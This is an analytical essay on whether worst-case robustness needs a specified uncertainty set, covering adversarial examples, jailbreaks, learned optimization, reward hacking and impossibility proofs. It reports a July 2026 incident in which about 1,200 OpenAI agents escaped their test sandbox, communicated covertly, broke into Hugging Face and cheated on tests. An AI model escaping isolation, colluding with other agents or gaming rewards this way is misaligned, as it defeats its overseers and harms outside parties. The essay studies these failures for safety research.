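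Kang and colleagues chose the six attacks and gave each a range of sizes, so the attacks were unforeseen only for the networks. The researchers do not claim that the list is exhaustive. The experiment therefore shows how well protection against one bounded set extends to others, which is a weaker test than an attacker who may do anything.

### A contest without a norm ball

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a test. In its contest, a defender submits a program that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers receive the program's code and trained parameters and may submit any picture. A single picture breaks the defense if a panel of human judges unanimously considers it an obvious bird and the program labels it "bicycle", or the reverse. To rule out programs that always abstain, the contest requires each program to label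 at least 80% of a private collection of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defense to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

The attacker still chooses from a set, which contains every picture that all the judges call an unmistakable bird or bicycle. Nobody can write this set as a formula, but people can check whether a given picture belongs to it. The organizers gave up automatic checking to get this wider set. Because each attack needed human judges, they limited every team to ten attacks a day. They also gave up any calculated guarantee. A defense that lasted 90 days would have shown only that nobody found a mistake in that time.

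Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that moved or rotated the picture. They expected many "uninteresting defenses" that worked only against those three, and intended to start the main contest once researchers could reliably defend against them. Their paper is a proposal and has no results from the main contest. The next year, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) applied a variant of adversarial training to the bird-and-bicycle pictures. Its "unrestricted" threat models include structural changes, rotations, translations, resizing and more than 17 common kinds of image corruption. That range is much wider than one small box, but it is still a list of changes a designer thought of. The paper shows altered pictures that the network labels correctly, but these are not evidence of how it would handle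 pictures chosen freely by a determined attacker.

### People searching for text that breaks a classifier

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the contest proposal, also suggested the project that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published as *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied whether adversarial training could prevent rare failures when the attacker had no distance limit. They noted that most adversarial training for images had studied small changes, and they allowed any text instead.

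Ziegler and colleagues' system reads three sentences of a story and writes one more, which must not introduce an injury to any character. One language model proposes continuations, and a second model, the classifier, rejects those it scores as likely to contain an injury. In this setting, a catastrophic failure is a continuation containing an injury that the classifier lets through. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries because people without special training can recognize them fairly easily, so human labellers could act as the failure predicate.

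The researchers trained the classifier on labelled excerpts from fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, trying to get injurious text past the classifier. In the second, another language model paraphrased the successful examples to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 examples using a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. To keep the comparison fair, every version of the classifier trained on 166,210 excerpts, with new examples replacing some of the original ones.

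Ziegler and colleagues measured how long the contractors needed to find one success.

| Average time to find one successful attack | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The time roughly doubled in both cases, although the 44-minute figure has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The remaining failures also seemed milder, but that judgement came from one researcher who rated ten examples per classifier.

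The improvement from adversarial training did not show up in an average-case test on 100,033 new excerpts of ordinary text. Of these, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed 2 of them both before and after the training. It was this reliable on ordinary text largely because of a very strict threshold, at which it rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. The strict threshold barely reduced the quality of story continuations. Human raters preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, and 50% would mean no loss of quality.

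Doubling the time needed to break the classifier helps against an attacker with limited time. It does not limit the worst case, because contractors could still break the final classifier in less than half an hour. The result also depends on who is searching. Members of the research team found more serious failures with the same tool than the contractors had, partly because they used different strategies. A system that searched faster or longer than a person might find others, and we can't estimate how many from the times measured here.

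### Language models and the missing boundary

Researchers still complain that the sets are too narrow. In February 2025, a one-day workshop at the University of Pennsylvania brought together researchers funded by a US National Science Foundation safety program and others who work on machine learning. Most of the funded researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, where safety often means staying inside a specified set of states. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), notes a growing recognition that many robustness methods work within "narrow and artificial threat models". It contrasts small pixel changes with the rain, fog and man-made alterations that cameras meet in practice, and calls for guarantees that extend to threats absent from training. For control systems, it calls for methods that can respond to unknown events, beyond the known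 safe sets. The report has no experiments and records the views of a single meeting, but it shows that people used to working with specified sets were looking for wider ones.

Rando and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more fundamental for language models, because the reason for using a small set no longer applies. In image classification, the small set excluded changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, which the classifier should label "dog". A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model past its safeguards and makes it produce harmful text. Because the rule against harmful text applies whatever the input, the attacker has no original input to stay close to, and there is no natural distance to limit.

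When any input counts as an attack, some attacks are trivial. For example, a user can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just supplied, and success reveals no new weakness. Researchers have no common standard for excluding such cases. Many threat models also allow the attacker to change the model itself, for instance by training it further. This would make no sense for an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to be wrong. Rando and colleagues list the difficulty of bounding attacks as an obstacle in five of the six research areas they examine.

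The definition of failure has also become vaguer. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often ask another language model to judge outputs. Rando and colleagues report that these judges are less reliable than people and may be open to attack themselves. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Ziegler and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by choosing a narrow rule and paying people to apply it, but a general-purpose assistant has no single rule of that kind.

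The search for a worst case has also become harder. Text changes in whole words or pieces of words, so following the gradient works much less well than with pixels. Rando and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers outperformed automatic methods at finding the most damaging inputs. The defenses they describe include training on known attacks, training against disturbances to a model's internal activations, and adding filters, but nobody can formally analyse the security of any of these. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but write that worst-case security has "barely improved".

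Rando and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that the field has finally begun to study real attackers and that its problems look worse only because researchers have stopped simplifying them. Researchers could define a toy uncertainty set for language models, such as attacks confined to a fixed-length prefix, but they have mostly preferred not to. Rando and colleagues answer that the right choice depends on a paper's purpose. Showing that a deployed model can cause harm is useful even without a precise definition of harm. To improve scientific understanding, in their view, researchers should work on well-defined sub-problems, as they did when they studied small pixel changes.

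Rando and colleagues agree with Gilmer and colleagues on one point, that authors should say whether they are studying security or something else. Defining the problem precisely does not remove the danger in the results of Kang and colleagues, where a better score on the precise set eventually came with worse protection outside it. Rando and colleagues also concede that even the precisely defined small-change problem is still open after a decade of work. They argue that researchers who cannot make progress on carefully limited problems have little hope with broader ones.

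## Why is a misaligned AI said to come with no uncertainty set?

In the image attacks and jailbreaks of the previous section, people searched for the damaging input, sometimes using a program. In the alignment argument, the AI system itself searches, and the harm comes from its own actions. The view that nobody can write down an uncertainty set for such a system is based on three claims from separate texts.

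1. Failures that almost never happen by chance can become likely when something searches for them.
2. People cannot list everything that a more capable agent might do, and in some domains they do not even know all the rules that determine what is possible.
3. Designers do not write the goal that a trained system ends up with, so they may not know what it is.

If all three are true, the designers do not know the system's goal or the means available to it, and they cannot dismiss the harmful means as too rare to matter.

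### A search that selects for failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI alignment, made the claim about search in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A security professional in the dialogue describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the program will not meet a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may find one. Yudkowsky treats the attacker's hostility as secondary, writing that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part".

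The KL balls described earlier show how far such a search is from a random disturbance. With random inputs, the probability of a bad one is 10⁻²³⁰⁰. A KL ball of radius 0.05 allows this to rise to about one in 100,000. An attacker who always sends a bad input has a distribution whose KL divergence from the random one is at least 5,296, and the maximum for any distribution over these inputs is about 5,526. A ball large enough to contain the attacker therefore contains nearly every distribution over these inputs, so the modeller might as well compute the worst case over all inputs.

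The uncertainty set for that worst case is the collection of all one-kilobyte inputs. It is enormous but finite, and anyone can check whether a given input belongs to it. The claim about search is therefore a reason to prefer a worst case to an average, but it does not by itself remove the set. The dialogue's only hint of a missing set is an aside in which the security professional would also question the one-kilobyte limit and ask what happens if the program receives a megabyte.

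### Options nobody can list

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot effectively imagine or search all its options there. The definition is in *Advanced agent properties*, an article on Arbital, a website where he explained many of his ideas about alignment. The classic case is an agent smarter than the people watching it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play at least as well by making them.

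Chess also shows that an unpredictable opponent can still have an uncertainty set. The rules determine every legal move in a position, so a spectator who has no idea which move Deep Blue will choose still knows it will be one of a few dozen.

In Yudkowsky's strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people lack, and can use them in strategies that people would not recognize as successful even if they saw them in advance. Somebody in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might think of bringing in water from the river, but would have no reason to think an air conditioner would work, even if shown a sketch of one. As a result, according to Arbital, people may not be able to put a low upper limit on how far the agent can succeed. This is the case in the two-option example at the start where the shortage has no limit and the robust rule cannot rank the options.

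The strength of the claim depends on the domain. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough to search completely. Arbital adds that this holds only while the program cannot act outside the game, for instance by using its own circuits as a radio transmitter and paying a bystander to attack its opponent. An advanced agent may also do no better than a person on a large problem that has one good solution and no partial progress leading towards it.

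An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than people overall, because it may search a part of the domain that people handle badly. Arbital suggests that most stories about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

A superintelligent system would not be omnipotent either. It would have limited computing power and incomplete information about its overseers' checks, and it would be bound by the laws of nature. These limits do define an uncertainty set, but probably one too wide to be useful, like the shortage of up to 1,000 in the earlier example.

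### A goal nobody wrote

Programmers choose a training objective, and training adjusts a network's parameters until the network scores well on it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens if the resulting network is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. This learned objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training, and the programmers do not specify it.

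Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The training objective gives 1 point for reaching a door. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things earn the same score in all of these mazes, so more training in similar mazes would never distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes to the red objects just as competently. Hubinger and colleagues write that away from the training situations, the difference between the two objectives could be "arbitrarily large".

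"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the conditions that produce learned optimizers very poorly understood, and accepts that designers might be able to prevent such optimizers altogether. It also assumes that an internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, and says that this assumption needs more work. To explain how a learned optimizer's objective can differ from the one it was trained on, it compares training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

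In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope rejects comparisons between evolution and AI training because evolution shaped brains only indirectly, through the genome, while researchers train the whole system directly. This objection matters less for Hubinger and colleagues, who offer evolution only as an analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny, and the maze example does not depend on the analogy.

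### What exactly has no set

Three things that affect the loss f(x, u) could lack an uncertainty set. The first is the true objective, meaning what the designers really want, which determines f itself. The second and third are the situations the system meets and the actions it can take, which are both part of u.

| What might lack a set | What the set would have to contain | Claims that bear on it |
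|---|---|---|
| The true objective | Everything the designers might really want | The unknown learned goal, but only indirectly |
| The situations met | Every environment and input after training | The search for failures; the unknown learned goal |
| The actions available | Everything the system could do | The search for failures; the options nobody can list |

The first row needs the qualification because Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two gaps. Their argument concerns the gap between the training objective and the objective the system learns. The other gap is between the training objective and what the designers want. It would remain even if the system learned its training objective perfectly, because that objective is usually a proxy reward.

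A small known set in one row can make up for ignorance in another. The agent that aims at red things causes no trouble as long as every maze has red doors and nothing else red, so a designer who could limit the situations would not need to know the goal. Similarly, if an agent can only move up, down, left or right in a simulated maze, the designer can compute the worst thing it could do there without knowing its goal. The argument that no set exists therefore depends on the claim about options, because without that claim somebody could in principle calculate a worst case even for an agent with an unknown goal and a powerful search.

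### Where the pressure comes from

The worst case was a cautious convention for the PILOT4 coefficients, but for a misaligned optimizer it is supposed to describe what would happen. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argues that this assumption is right for an AI working against its makers and wrong for the process that trains it.

Suppose a system has 1,000 ways of completing a task, of which 10 are harmful, and a filter blocks 9 of the 10. The filter reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.1% if the system chooses at random, but it doesn't help if the system is looking for a harmful way, because the system will take the one that remains. Shlegeris, like Yudkowsky, therefore rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a few of an AI's possible actions would be disastrous.

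Training is different because it does not search for a system that will harm its designers. If half of the systems training might produce were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Making misaligned systems rarer reduces the risk in proportion, even if some remain possible. Shlegeris admits that he confused the two cases himself until shortly before he wrote the post.

His distinction changes what the designers need for each part of the problem. They need a probability distribution over the systems that training might produce, or an ambiguity set if they are unsure of the distribution, because a worst case over all possible systems would be too pessimistic. They need the worst case only for what a misaligned system does once it exists. Suppose one training method produces such a system 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the loss is 100 in either case.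 The worst cases are equal, as they were when both options had a floor of −100, but the expected losses are 10 and 1. Nobody can currently measure those percentages, though, which makes the comparison hard to carry out.

Shlegeris also relies less on strong uncontainability than Yudkowsky does. He gives less weight to the possibility that a system uses unknown physics to escape from an isolated computer. He thinks a misaligned system would more likely wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, which they would want to do anyway to make money from it. That strategy is easy to list in advance, but knowing about it would not make it easy to stop.

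A more basic objection is that there may be no adversary. If a system is trying to defeat its safeguards, its designers have already made a mistake, so it seems odd to assume such a system while designing a good one. Pope disputes one reason to expect an adversary, Yudkowsky's worry that a system trained to predict people's preferences would look for ways to make those preferences easier to predict. Pope replies that such systems predict without wanting to predict, just as people see without organizing their lives around seeing well.

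*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay replying to sceptics, concedes that the standard explanations fail to persuade many people and offers one that doesn't require an enemy. Designers always rely on assumptions about what a system can learn. If an assumption is false, a more powerful learner is more likely to discover that, so the designers would be safer with a weaker one. The essay cites an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects for low numbers of adults. Fertility fell in some groups, but in others the insects developed more slowly, and in others they ate more of one another's young. Nobody was working against Wade, but there were several ways to keep the number of adults low.

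The essay applies this to a superintelligent programmer whose trainers reward good performance and penalize the security flaws they find. If it writes a program with a flaw they cannot detect, they give it the highest reward, and so teach it to write undetectable flaws.

A reader of the essay objected that a system might know that an assumption would fail and not exploit it, or even tell people. This is a good objection, because a system can find a loophole without exploiting it. The insect experiment doesn't establish a worst case either. Selection favoured whatever kept the adult population small, and some of the results were gruesome, but nothing drove the insects towards the outcome that Wade would have liked least. The experiment suggests that designers' lists of possible responses tend to be incomplete, but treating the response as the worst one possible also requires assuming that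 the system's goal conflicts with the designers' goal.

### Not running the search at all

Yudkowsky agrees with part of the sceptics' objection. In the 2017 dialogue he writes that an AI system should never run a search that will hurt people if it succeeds. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* develops this into a design rule that the operators and the AI should never come into conflict. Letting the system look for an escape and making sure that it finds none would require the designers to have thought of every class of strategy. They can never be confident of that, because they can list only strategies that people can think of. Barriers still have a place, just as engineers build a containment shell for a nuclear power plant without intending the core to melt.

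Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to follow the rule. Designers can align the system well enough in a domain that they would not mind if any search there succeeded, or they can keep it from searching there. Neither requires a list of harmful strategies. The dialogue similarly recommends that the system use only methods the operator has approved, rather than any method the operator has not forbidden. Part of Yudkowsky's answer to the missing uncertainty set is therefore to replace it with a smaller set that people can specify, such as a list of approved methods.

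The principle is hard to implement because harmful searches tend to be part of useful ones. A capable enough system that looks for ways to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Arbital describes some attempted repairs. If the designers add a rule that makes the system want a shutdown button to exist, it will still want nobody to press the button. If they also make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it will want people not to want it. Arbital calls implementing the principle "a major open problem".

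Yudkowsky and the sceptics therefore agree that a well-designed system would not be an adversary. They disagree about how likely designers are to build such a system, which the definition of an uncertainty set does not help settle.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), citing an independent report, describes how around 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, cooperated to cheat on the tests. The incident is a rough test of the claim about options,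 because the evaluators had to decide in advance what the agents might do and guard against it.

They had anticipated this general kind of conduct. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* reports that OpenAI considered it too risky to give such capable models open internet access, so it placed them on isolated computers whose only opening was a service for fetching software packages. Cheating was also familiar, and OpenAI points to examples from a decade earlier of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 the research organization METR had documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against users' intentions, some of which involved escapes from test environments. *How OpenAI Lost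 Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers quoted in the press saw the break-in as the first real case of something researchers had long feared.

Some OpenAI employees had even seen parts of it happening, so the limits of human imagination do not explain the failures that followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. A security alert followed on June 27, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says the people who led its response in early July did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

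The evaluators had not foreseen the agents' particular methods. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, found their own way to exchange messages, and divided the work among themselves. Some of their behavior would have been hard to predict even by asking what would most improve their scores. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after obtaining the answers, because they had read a public description of the test in which the method also counted. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. This fits Arbital's remark that an agent can be unpredictable without being more competent than people.

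None of the published accounts describes anything like the air conditioner. A security engineer who had heard the plan beforehand would have recognized that it might work, since attackers often look for unknown flaws. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) describes the conduct as "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels than its author had considered. The evaluators could name the outcome they feared, but they could not list the ways to reach it. The incident is therefore evidence for the ordinary form of uncontainability, not the strong one.

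That conclusion depends on limited investigations. OpenAI set the terms for the outside researchers and limited them to one week of the two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, though it was one of the models that had taken part, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Investigators might well miss a strategy that people could not recognize, so the fact that they did not report one is weak evidence that none occurred.

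The incident also bears on the dispute about where the pressure comes from. OpenAI found that one training run had increasingly rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. In one case, an agent received a high reward after using a flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate. As Shlegeris would expect, the training process was not hostile to OpenAI, but it reinforced conduct that OpenAI did not want, which is how the trouble starts according to the essay on adversarial training.

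Other specialists thought the lesson was more ordinary. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University suggested in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy", and Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said such a test needs a computer with no internet connection. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that a system seeking a goal will take paths nobody intended, so the limits must lie outside its reasoning, where it cannot override them.

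On this view, the evaluators needed to leave the agents fewer possible actions, which they could have done without foreseeing the flaw. Removing the connection would have closed the route to Hugging Face whatever flaws the software had. Yudkowsky would accept the isolated computer as a fallback but still worry about an escape that nobody had imagined. The July incident cannot settle that disagreement, because the agents had an opening to the internet and used it.

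## Is a worst case without a set ill-posed, or only hard?

Mathematicians, following Jacques Hadamard, call a problem well posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and the solution changes only a little when the data change a little. In arguments about worst cases, "ill-posed" can mean any of four complaints, and not all of them fit that definition. We can see how they differ in the earlier two-option example, where the fragile option A yields 10 − 8u at a shortage of u and the sturdier option B yields 4 − u.

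| Complaint | How it arises in the example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The worst case is infinite | u has no limit, so A and B both guarantee minus infinity | A limit on u, or a comparison by regret |
| All decisions tie | u has no limit, but no payoff falls below −100, so both guarantee −100 | A second criterion, such as the shortage at which each option hits the floor |
| No decision is acceptable | u can reach 1,000, so even the better option, B, guarantees only −996 | A smaller set, a lower requirement or a new option |
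| Nobody has stated the problem | Someone says "things could go very badly" without saying what u measures or what the options pay | A statement of the problem |

An infinite worst case is ill-posed by Hadamard's test because it has no finite value, and a tie is ill-posed because the solution is not unique. A problem can be well-posed even if its best answer is terrible. For instance, if a manager needs a payoff of at least 0, A is acceptable for shortages up to 1.25 and B for shortages up to 4. Beyond 4, the robust rule still selects B, but B no longer meets the manager's requirement.

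The worst case can be finite even when the uncertainty set is unlimited. Suppose there is also an option C, which pays 1 whatever the shortage. The worst case for A and B is still minus infinity, so the robust rule selects C. *Adjustability in Robust Linear Optimization*, a paper on the timing of decisions, gives a general version of this for linear problems. If the problem has a finite answer, some worst case lies in the bounded part of the uncertainty set, even if the set is unbounded in other directions.

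For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to option C is not building the system. The comparison holds only if the consequences of not building are limited, which people who worry about less careful rivals would dispute. If those consequences are limited, a worst case without a set gives a definite answer, but the same one for every system, however carefully it was designed.

### When nobody has fixed the order of moves

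*Adjustability in Robust Linear Optimization* uses the word "ill-posed" for a problem with a missing specification. A decision-maker cares about the worst case and knows the uncertainty set, but does not know whether she must decide before or after the uncertain quantities become known. Without knowing this, she cannot write down the usual min-max problem.

The paper bounds the answer by solving two extreme versions of the problem. In one, the decision maker commits to everything in advance, and in the other, she decides everything after seeing the uncertain quantities. If she learns some of them along the way, her result must lie between the two.

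With a shortage between 0 and 1, committing in advance guarantees 3, from option B. Choosing after seeing the shortage also guarantees 3, because the better option pays 3 at a shortage of 1, so the order makes no difference. The order matters if B is replaced by an option D that pays 2 + 8u, perhaps a product that sells well when supplies are short. Committing in advance then guarantees only 2, because A pays 2 at a shortage of 1 and D pays 2 when there is none. Choosing afterwards guarantees 6, the payoff at a shortage of 0.5. The decision-maker knows that the worst-case payoff lies between 2 and 6. According to the paper, a wide gap is a reason to postpone decisions and pay for better information. If the gap is zero in a game against an attacker, the defender does not need to find out what the attacker plans.

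The paper assumes a known uncertainty set, but the same trick can sometimes work without one. Suppose a modeller knows only that the largest possible shortage is between 1 and 50. B's guaranteed payoff could then be anywhere from 3 to −46, but B beats A at every possible limit, so the modeller can choose B without knowing the limit. For a misaligned optimizer, the small set might contain the harmful strategies people have already seen, and the large set everything physically possible. If every design allows the worst imaginable outcome under the large set, the designs tie there, and comparing them at the two extremes does not show which to choose.

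### No free lunch

In December 2021, readers argued about this question under Shlegeris's post on worst-case thinking. One called the worst case the "second-simplest assumption" a person could make about a situation, after the best case. Another replied that in machine learning, solving a problem under worst-case assumptions is usually impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem. The second reader was apparently Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher on robust machine learning, since a participant in a later discussion on the LessWrong page of the user .CLI attributes a remark from the same exchange to the account jsteinhardt.

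AISafety.info's introductory article *What are the no free lunch theorems* states the basic result that, averaged over all possible learning tasks, every learning algorithm does equally well. For example, suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. Each pair of digits begins two of the eight possible sequences, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so the program's prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every program therefore gets four of the eight right, whether it looks for patterns or always predicts 0. An opponent who picks the sequence can make any program that does not guess at random wrong every time.

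This problem does have an uncertainty set, which contains all eight sequences. The programs tie because the set excludes nothing. According to *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), the theorem applies to optimization but only to certain aspects of supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples.

AISafety.info's article answers people who think the theorem rules out general intelligence by pointing out that the theorem depends on the full set. An AI system only has to perform well in our universe, which is far from random, so it need not do well on random sequences or on ones designed to trick it. This is a good answer about capabilities but is less reassuring about safety, because an adversary would look for exactly the situations that trick a safeguard, though the adversary too can only use situations that our universe permits.

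David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson in the 2021 thread. He argued that the theorems make worst-case problems "too easy, so easy it's trivial", because a brute-force search is already optimal. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,000 boxes, with no clue to which one. Any order of opening them may leave the prize until last, so in the worst case no method does better than opening them from left to right.

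Steinhardt answered that people want an acceptable solution, and the min-max solution will usually be unacceptably bad. The two positions are compatible, since the best way of opening the boxes is easy to find but still slow. One participant wrote, more generally, that optimizing for the worst case is usually easier than optimizing for the average, while reaching a fixed standard in the worst case is harder. Reaching the standard is harder because a worst case is never better than the average, so any decision that meets the standard in the worst case also meets it on average. In the discussion on .CLI's page, the participant who named Steinhardt thought the min-max solution would be acceptable if people could specify perfectly what they value, but conceded that this is not a safe assumption in practice.

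Steinhardt accepted that a researcher can assume the worst about one part of a problem, but said the researcher has to choose which part. In an earlier paper he had made a few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else, and he admitted that they were not reasonable enough for the method to work in practice. He was more hopeful about assumptions that come from experiments, and expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment "entirely impossible". That forecast may be right, but it does not follow from the no-free-lunch theorem, which covers only the case where nothing is excluded.

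Steinhardt also forecast that Redwood Research could not make language models fully robust with the techniques then available. The following year, Ziegler and colleagues' contractors could still break Redwood's final classifier. One failed defense is consistent with his general view but does not show that a defense is impossible.

### Worst-case goals that people can meet

Another participant in the 2021 thread thought the answer depends on the goal. Nobody can make good predictions in the worst case, but low regret in the worst case is a sensible goal. In online learning, where a program makes one prediction after another, regret is the program's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in some comparison group.

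Suppose a program follows the advice of two forecasters, and each round's loss lies between 0 and 1. A standard method gives more weight to whichever forecaster has done better so far, and keeps the regret over T rounds below √(T·ln 2/2). This limit is about 19 over 1,000 rounds and 59 over 10,000, so the limit on average regret per round falls from 1.9% to 0.6% of the largest possible loss. The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses to hurt the program.

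This method needs no restriction on what the opponent does because the loss in each round is at most 1 and the program is compared with only two forecasters. If both forecasters are terrible, the program can have low regret and still do terribly.

*Low stakes alignment* applies similar reasoning to AI systems whose individual decisions never matter much. When circumstances change, such a system may behave badly for a while, but its developers keep retraining it on new data, and the total harm done while it adapts is small. The essay compares this to an online regret bound. Researchers can prove such a bound for gradient-based training when the loss is convex (roughly, it has a single valley), but they usually cannot prove much for neural networks. The reasoning also does not address the main fear about a misaligned optimizer, that one action could do irreversible damage before anyone retrains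 it.

The participant who defended regret also hoped people could demand, even in the worst case, that a robot never deliberately kill its owner, but did not know whether this was achievable. This goal narrows what counts as failure. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule it out, because a robot can fail at every task without killing anyone, for instance by standing still. In a related discussion, one writer compared failures like deliberate killing to an unzipping program that starts recording the user's keystrokes when it opens a malicious file. Correct programming can prevent this for every possible file, however badly some of them compress. A useful robot is much harder to restrict, and nobody has a precise test for "deliberately".

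### A worst case over all policies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on proxy rewards, the measurable objectives on which developers train systems in place of the true one. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation, and a stochastic policy may choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if a change of policy can raise the expected total of one while lowering that of the other. An unhackable proxy is safe to optimize in a strong sense, because no change of policy that raises its expected total can lower that of the true reward.

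In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no increase in the proxy leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms.

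That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns half of the highest possible proxy reward (1 out of 2) but a third of the highest possible true reward (1 out of 3). Suppose a second robot cleans the whole house with probability 5/12, halfway between a third and a half, and otherwise does nothing. On average, it earns less proxy reward than the first robot (0.83 compared with 1) but more true reward (1.25 compared with 1).

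The same construction works whenever some policy earns different shares of the maximum proxy reward and the maximum true reward, because a mixture of the best and worst policies can always fall between those shares. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can depend on the system's history, and a more difficult one for policies that depend only on the current situation. In both cases, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The same condition applies when we consider only policies that are close to the best or nearly deterministic.

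However, any finite set of policies that differ in what they do has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This includes the set of all deterministic policies in the finite environments they study. A designer's own proxy may still be hackable, as the one that rewards only the attic is.

Skalse and colleagues thus have a completely specified set, and their theorem is another case of a well-posed question with a discouraging answer. They conclude that people must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or limiting the optimization. They also call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts even tiny or harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would be hackable if some policy washed no dishes but solved climate change. They suggest ignoring reversals below a chosen size, and stress that a hackable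 proxy will not necessarily be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which also calls the definition particularly strict, proves a repaired proxy unhackable over just two policies, the one that is best for the proxy and a reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker than one over all the policies a system might learn.

### Proofs that alignment is impossible to check

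Some writers make the stronger claim that no procedure for checking aligned behaviour can work. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking those that an organization's policy forbids. He concludes that some adversarial prompts will "evade any policy".

His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a checker could verify the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" for some forbidden prompt x. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt. The number n takes up only about log₂ n bits of this program, or 20 bits if n is a million, and the rest has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the program is therefore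 shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement the checker verified. So for such n the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

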